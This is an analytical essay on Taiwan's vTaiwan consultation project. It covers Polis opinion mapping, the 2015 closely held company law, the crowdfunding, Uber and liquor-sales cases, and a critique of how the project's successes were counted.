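The original vTaiwan procedure did not include Polis, the opinion-mapping program that the project later used to find agreement among thousands of people. The first cases ran on the Discourse forum, and g0v's inventory lists UberX, in July 2015, as the first to use Polis. By then the company-law amendment had already passed. Many readers know vTaiwan for its use of Polis because most descriptions date from after the change. In *vTaiwan*, Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2018) chose UberX as their case study, and Tang has since recommended labelling the process they describe "circa 2016".

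Chia-liang Kao, the g0v co-founder, brought Polis to vTaiwan. Barry recounts that organisers of open-source conferences in Taiwan were stuck in a dispute, and that Kao introduced them to the program, which showed them where the opposing camps agreed. vTaiwan then adopted it for cases where the government had no definite proposal to discuss. On g0v's page, Billy gives Uber and online alcohol sales as examples. vTaiwan used Polis at the preparation stage to find out what people thought the question was.

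A participant in Polis sees short statements by other people and clicks "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each. Anyone can add a statement, but nobody can reply to one, so participants can't argue back and forth. The program keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compares the rows, places people who voted alike near one another on a map, and divides them into groups.

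The groups matter because a simple total can hide a split. Imagine 100 participants, 80 in one group and 20 in the other. All 80 agree with one statement and all 20 disagree, so it has 80 per cent support. A second statement has 75 per cent support, from 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. The first statement has the larger total, but the map shows that only the second has support in both groups, so it is the better place to begin a negotiation.

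Barry writes that participation rose a hundredfold after the change, from tens of people per subject, and that the opening phase no longer needed moderators. The software was not the only reason participation rose, since the organisers also advertised the surveys on Facebook and far more people had an opinion about Uber than about share transfers.

Polis serves the same purpose as the IETF's hum, but for a much larger crowd. In the example above, a quarter of the participants did not agree with the statement that had support in both groups, and one of them may have seen a serious flaw in it. Polis records the disagreement but not the reason for it. To learn the reasons, the volunteers still had to bring experts, scholars and internet users together to debate in a broadcast meeting.

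## The first cases, and how far they depended on the minister

The closely held company law grew out of Tsai asking the hackathon whether Taiwanese start-ups could stop registering in the Cayman Islands. It is the best case for finding out what the consultation changed, because the government published the early draft, the minutes and the bill.

### What founders could not do at home

A start-up's founders typically have skills but little cash, while its investors have cash and want some protection for it. The accounting firm KPMG (2015) compared the cabinet's bill with the existing rules for a company limited by shares. Those rules left founders and investors little to arrange for themselves. Every share had a face value, nobody could pay for shares with work, shareholders could sell to anyone, and the law narrowly limited the rights that a special class of shares could carry.

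A company could not issue shares below face value, so two founders who wanted 800,000 shares with a face value of NT$10 each had to put in NT$8 million in cash or other assets. If the shares had no face value, the founders could pay NT$80,000 and a later investor could pay many times more per share. Founders could also lose control of their company. Investors who bought 60 of its 100 shares would outvote them, unless the founders' 40 shares carried, say, ten votes each. Officials at the Ministry of Economic Affairs read the Company Act as forbidding shares with multiple votes.

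At the public meeting on 12 March 2015, a venture capitalist said that founders feared losing control of their companies more than anything except perhaps the trouble of running them. According to the official minutes, growing companies had until then needed an offshore structure for founders to keep control.

### From the draft to the statute

Discussion opened on 1 February. Five days later the programme's official site published a full draft that the government had commissioned. The accompanying notice, vTaiwan's *Draft Amendment of The Company "Act Regarding Closed Corporations"* (2015), argued that legislators had written the existing rules for large corporations, and that a few people who work closely together do better with their own terms. The public could therefore read the draft nearly six weeks before the working group formed on 17 March.

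The forum drew 132 contributions. A founder of the crowdfunding site flyingV told the March meeting that many of them were useful and that later talks should build on them. Chen Yen-liang, a law professor at National Taipei University, raised the most basic objection at the meeting. Taiwan already had a simpler form, the limited company, which about 470,000 firms used, compared with some 150,000 companies limited by shares. Chen asked why the government didn't loosen the rules for limited companies instead, since many start-ups in Berlin took that form. Professor Shao, who had worked on the draft, replied that businesses wanted the share company and that officials had paid far more attention to its rules. The flyingV founder added that investors would not put money into a limited company.

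Chen did not get his way. A ministry director said officials were still collecting opinions, but he also told the meeting where in the Company Act the new section would go. By then the choice of company form was probably no longer open, despite the rule against preset solutions.

The details were more open. Most of the specific objections came from Chen and from a lawyer, Szutu Chia-heng, and the final text dealt with them as follows:

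| Objection on 12 March | Law of June 2015 |
|---|---|
| The draft says the charter "may" restrict share transfers, which is too vague a definition (Szutu) | The charter must restrict transfers, and the company may have at most 50 shareholders |
| Can shares with and without a face value exist side by side? (Szutu) | No, the company must choose one kind |
| What happens to special shares, or shares without a face value, when the company changes form? (Szutu) | The new section has no rule on this |
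| Young companies should be able to decide in writing, without meetings (Szutu) | Shareholders can, if the charter provides for it and all of them agree; the section has no such rule for boards |
| Letting the chairman stand in for the supervisor makes a player the referee (Chen) | The exemption from having a supervisor is gone |
| Without a check on capital, who knows that founders have paid in? (Chen) | Accountants still certify the capital, but contributions other than cash need no appraisal |

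Szutu also proposed a quicker route. He believed that most of the limits on special shares came from the ministry's own interpretive letters, which it could simply withdraw. Officials answered that the wording of the Act prevented this and that a sudden change could unsettle existing companies. Chen agreed that only a statute could allow shares with extra votes. The new law allowed them, but only for closely held companies.

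Several of these changes closely match the objections, but the meeting may not have caused them, because the ministry was also consulting elsewhere. The two men were experts whom any ministry might have invited to an ordinary hearing. The matches are better evidence that publishing a draft early and debating it on the record is useful than that the 132 contributions were valuable.

Any changes the public made to the bill came before it reached the legislature on 1 May. The committee approved it on 1 June, with support from both main parties according to Tang's slides. The Legislative Yuan's gazette, which prints the cabinet's text beside the committee's, shows that the committee accepted thirteen of the fourteen new articles unchanged. It added three paragraphs to the other that would have let a company do without a board or a supervisor. Chen had already objected in March to dropping the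 supervisor. The paragraphs were gone by the third reading, which *Amendment to Taiwan Company Act Establishes New Section* (2015), a notice from the law firm TIPLO, dates to 15 June. The law the president promulgated on 1 July contains the cabinet's version of all fourteen articles. (g0v's list of milestones has members of parliament signing it into law in June, which must refer to the vote.)

g0v's inventory records that STLI and Shao supplied the law's wording. Participants criticised this expert draft, and the ministry appears to have accepted some of the criticism, which is still more than the e-forum achieved in 2014. The vTaiwan page of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists the law as a "crowdsourced bill", which is wrong if it means that the crowd wrote it.

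The law took effect on 4 September. In *2015 年公司法與證券交易法發展回顧*, a scholarly review of the year's company law, 林 compared the old rules to large shoes on small feet, but asked whether the new form protected small shareholders well enough. The minutes of the March meeting list founders, investors, accountants, lawyers and professors, but nobody who represented small shareholders as a group.

Few new companies used the closely held company form at first, as 政治大學 (National Chengchi University) acknowledged in answers about a later general reform of the Company Act. The experts preparing that reform, the 公司法全盤修正修法委員會, thought the 2015 section met an urgent need but left the basic problem unsolved. They wanted its looser rules for all companies that don't offer shares to the public. In July 2018 the legislature extended two features of the 2015 law to those companies, shares without a face value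 and shares with extra votes, as KPMG's alert on the reform explains.

### Crowdfunding

vTaiwan's other opening case concerned equity-based crowdfunding, in which a company sells shares to many small investors through a website. The Financial Supervisory Commission could issue the rules itself, without a vote in the legislature, and it did so in April 2015, less than three months after the discussion opened.

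The participants' influence is easier to identify here. The inventory sorts vTaiwan's drafts by who supplied the wording, and its one example of collaboration with internet users is the thresholds for how much money a company could raise. The regulator adopted the participants' advice on these. The evidence is a single line by the project's own contributors, but they credited ministries, a retired judge and STLI with other texts in the same list, so there is little reason to suspect that they exaggerated the participants' role in this one.

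The two cases also overlapped in the company law. A closely held company may not offer shares to the public except through a licensed crowdfunding platform, and even then it may have no more than 50 shareholders. A company with four founders could therefore take on at most 46 investors.

### Uber and online liquor sales

UberX, the service in which drivers carried passengers in private cars, went to vTaiwan in July 2015 and drew many more people. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* counts over 4,500 participants, who voted on 145 statements in Polis. MIT Technology Review reports that the group against Uber was about twice the size of the group in favour, yet seven statements won almost universal approval. One was in favour of "a fair regulatory regime", which people could support while disagreeing completely about what was fair. Others were specific enough to use, such as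 that private cars carrying passengers should be registered and that drivers should be free to work for several fleets.

Tang took the seven statements into a meeting with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. Accounts of the result differ. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a draft bill that went to parliament, while MIT Technology Review describes new regulations. Billy Lin, the forum moderator, says only that the case helped bring about the government's "diversified taxi" scheme, a new class of taxi that passengers book by app.

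Online liquor sales are the clearest example of agreement without a law. The Ministry of Finance decided around 2011 to make them legal, then spent about four years in talks with merchants, online shops and groups worried about children buying alcohol. In March 2016 about 450 people took part on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended that only a few platforms sell alcohol, and that buyers pay by credit card and collect their orders at convenience stores, where staff could check their age. Colin Megill of Polis said the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" because each side was willing to give the other what it wanted. Megill had an interest in promoting his software, but the recommendations do give something to both sides.

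The government turned them into a bill in late April. In May Tsai Ing-wen, who had no connection to the minister's office or programme, became president, and her administration withdrew all the bills awaiting approval in the legislature. Nobody had revived this one by the summer of 2018. This blanket withdrawal was not a judgement on vTaiwan or its participants, but it shows that an agreement between the parties concerned could not protect a bill from a change of government.

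### Who counted the successes

By June 2015 only one in forty of vTaiwan's subscribers had joined a discussion. The site then had eleven subjects and 45 working-group members, or about four people per subject if nobody belonged to more than one group. On g0v's page for journalists, Billy Lin confirms that most cases never attracted many participants, including some that the press covered.

Small numbers of participants do little harm to a method that weighs objections instead of counting supporters, but they matter more when people present the results as the will of the public. By 2018 MIT Technology Review was reporting that 200,000 people had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. Yang and Bachmann (2025) give the same figure in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, so either hardly anyone joined in between or the figure had not been updated.

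The claimed success rate has a similar history. In January 2017 Tang, by then digital minister, wrote in g0v's milestones that vTaiwan had discussed nineteen topics and that sixteen of them (84 per cent) had contributed to "decisive government action". In August 2018 the project's website gave the rate as 80 per cent of 26 cases, and vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) gives it as 80 per cent of more than 28. Yang and Bachmann write that vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, which seems to count every case in the 2018 figure as a law.

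"Decisive government action" covers very different results. The company case led to a statute, the crowdfunding case to a regulation, and a case on open data to principles that the National Development Council adopted in November 2015, along with a licence that officials and volunteers had written together. The liquor bill might qualify too, since the government drafted it and sent it on. These results don't show how much the consultation contributed, because ministries had nominated nearly all the cases and may have acted anyway. Nobody has compared them with similar proposals that didn't go through vTaiwan, which would be needed to judge its effect.

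### The argument that it was all Tsai

Billy Lin attributes vTaiwan's early success to one powerful minister, who connected the volunteers' procedure to policymaking from inside the government. By his account, Tsai could halt a case she cared about, hand it to vTaiwan, and then steer the result back through the ministries, using her authority where they resisted. He concludes that politics was at the core of vTaiwan's success, and that anyone who looks only at the technology will be amazed by the results.

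Lisa, who later ran the volunteers' meetings, reached much the same view. She described a bargain in which the community found the people affected and stayed neutral, while the minister made the government respond. The weakness of this bargain was that only the minister had any power.

Lisa went further in July 2024, in an interview for a report that Wikimedia Taiwan wrote for the digital ministry. (The report gives only her Chinese online name, spelt slightly differently, but the details of her career in the project match.) She said that a minister without portfolio has little real power and that officials are practised at stalling one. Through vTaiwan, Tsai could demand a topic from each ministry, have it discussed in public, and then ask officials whether they meant to ignore public opinion. Recordings of the meetings show officials who plainly resented having to come after work. Lisa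 said the cases succeeded because the government wanted them done, which was why it had brought them.

If she is right, Tsai got ministries to listen to the volunteers, and their forum in turn gave her more influence over those ministries. Tsai might not have needed the volunteers if she had had a department of her own.

The best reply to Lin and Lisa is that a minister can make officials attend a meeting but cannot tell them what is wrong with their draft. Tsai's authority does not explain why the company law came to require restrictions on share transfers, or how the regulator arrived at its crowdfunding thresholds. Lisa herself supplies some of the evidence for this view. She recalled a friend in a government legal department who had to produce a draft bill within two days by copying bits from elsewhere. Otherwise, officials would commission a professor or a lawyer and show the result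 to about five dependable experts. She thought vTaiwan was an improvement on this. Officials in charge of medical affairs also welcomed it, because they wanted telemedicine and the forum helped them move faster and reach people they didn't already know.

There is less evidence that open discussion won consent. The company law passed six weeks after it reached the legislature, but President Ma's party held the majority there, and hardly anyone stood to lose from giving start-ups another kind of company. The liquor case is better evidence, since the parties had been deadlocked for years, but their consent was not enough to get that bill passed.

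### After May 2016

Jaclyn Tsai's departure offers a rough test. If the method had been enough, cases should have kept arriving and producing results without her.

In August 2016, after Tsai had left the cabinet and before Tang joined it, vTaiwan began discussing a "sandbox" for financial technology, in which firms could try out services that existing rules didn't allow. The sandbox became law, and vTaiwan lists it among its achievements. This is the best evidence that the project could outlast its founding minister, although Tang was in office for the later stages and Tsai still had some connection with it. Lisa remembered volunteers meeting in the evenings in the conference room of Tsai's law firm.

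vTaiwan later declined. It took up nineteen topics in its first two years, about seven in the next year and a half, and only a few more in the following five years. In 2018 Karen Yu, a legislator from the new ruling party, said that it was "not a huge priority" for the government and had at times nearly ended. By December 2019, four to eight people were attending the weekly meetings. In vTaiwan's account for newcomers, the volunteers write that their counterparts in government disappeared.

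This fits the argument about Tsai, but other things changed at the same time. Lisa believed that the Ma government listened because protesters had frightened it, and that the next government had not experienced that fear. Join took over some of vTaiwan's work and had nearly five million users by 2018. Lisa also thought that Tang, as minister, had neither the means nor the inclination to give ministries orders. Tang commissioned research institutes instead.

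Lisa also blamed herself, half seriously. She had disliked seeing officials dragged to meetings, and wanted to work only with those who had a real question to discuss. She told Tang to step back, because a project run by a minister could hardly be called a community project. One case from this period, on intimate images shared without consent, was the first that no ministry had proposed. It ran as a Polis survey in the summer of 2017. Lisa's interviewer seems to have had this case in mind when recalling one that ended in the view that existing law was sufficient. Lisa did not consider that a bad result. She doubted that success should be measured by whether the law changed, since people might not want it changed.

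vTaiwan revived in July 2023, when it joined a programme in which OpenAI paid for experiments in public input on AI. In December 2024 it held a round table with the Taiwan Network Information Center on how Taiwan should regulate AI, to gather opinions for the government's proposed basic law on the subject. According to Yang and Bachmann, the organisers used Polis to map where participants agreed, and tracked how their views shifted during the workshops. vTaiwan was thus again consulting the public on a bill, as a volunteer project with no minister of its own.
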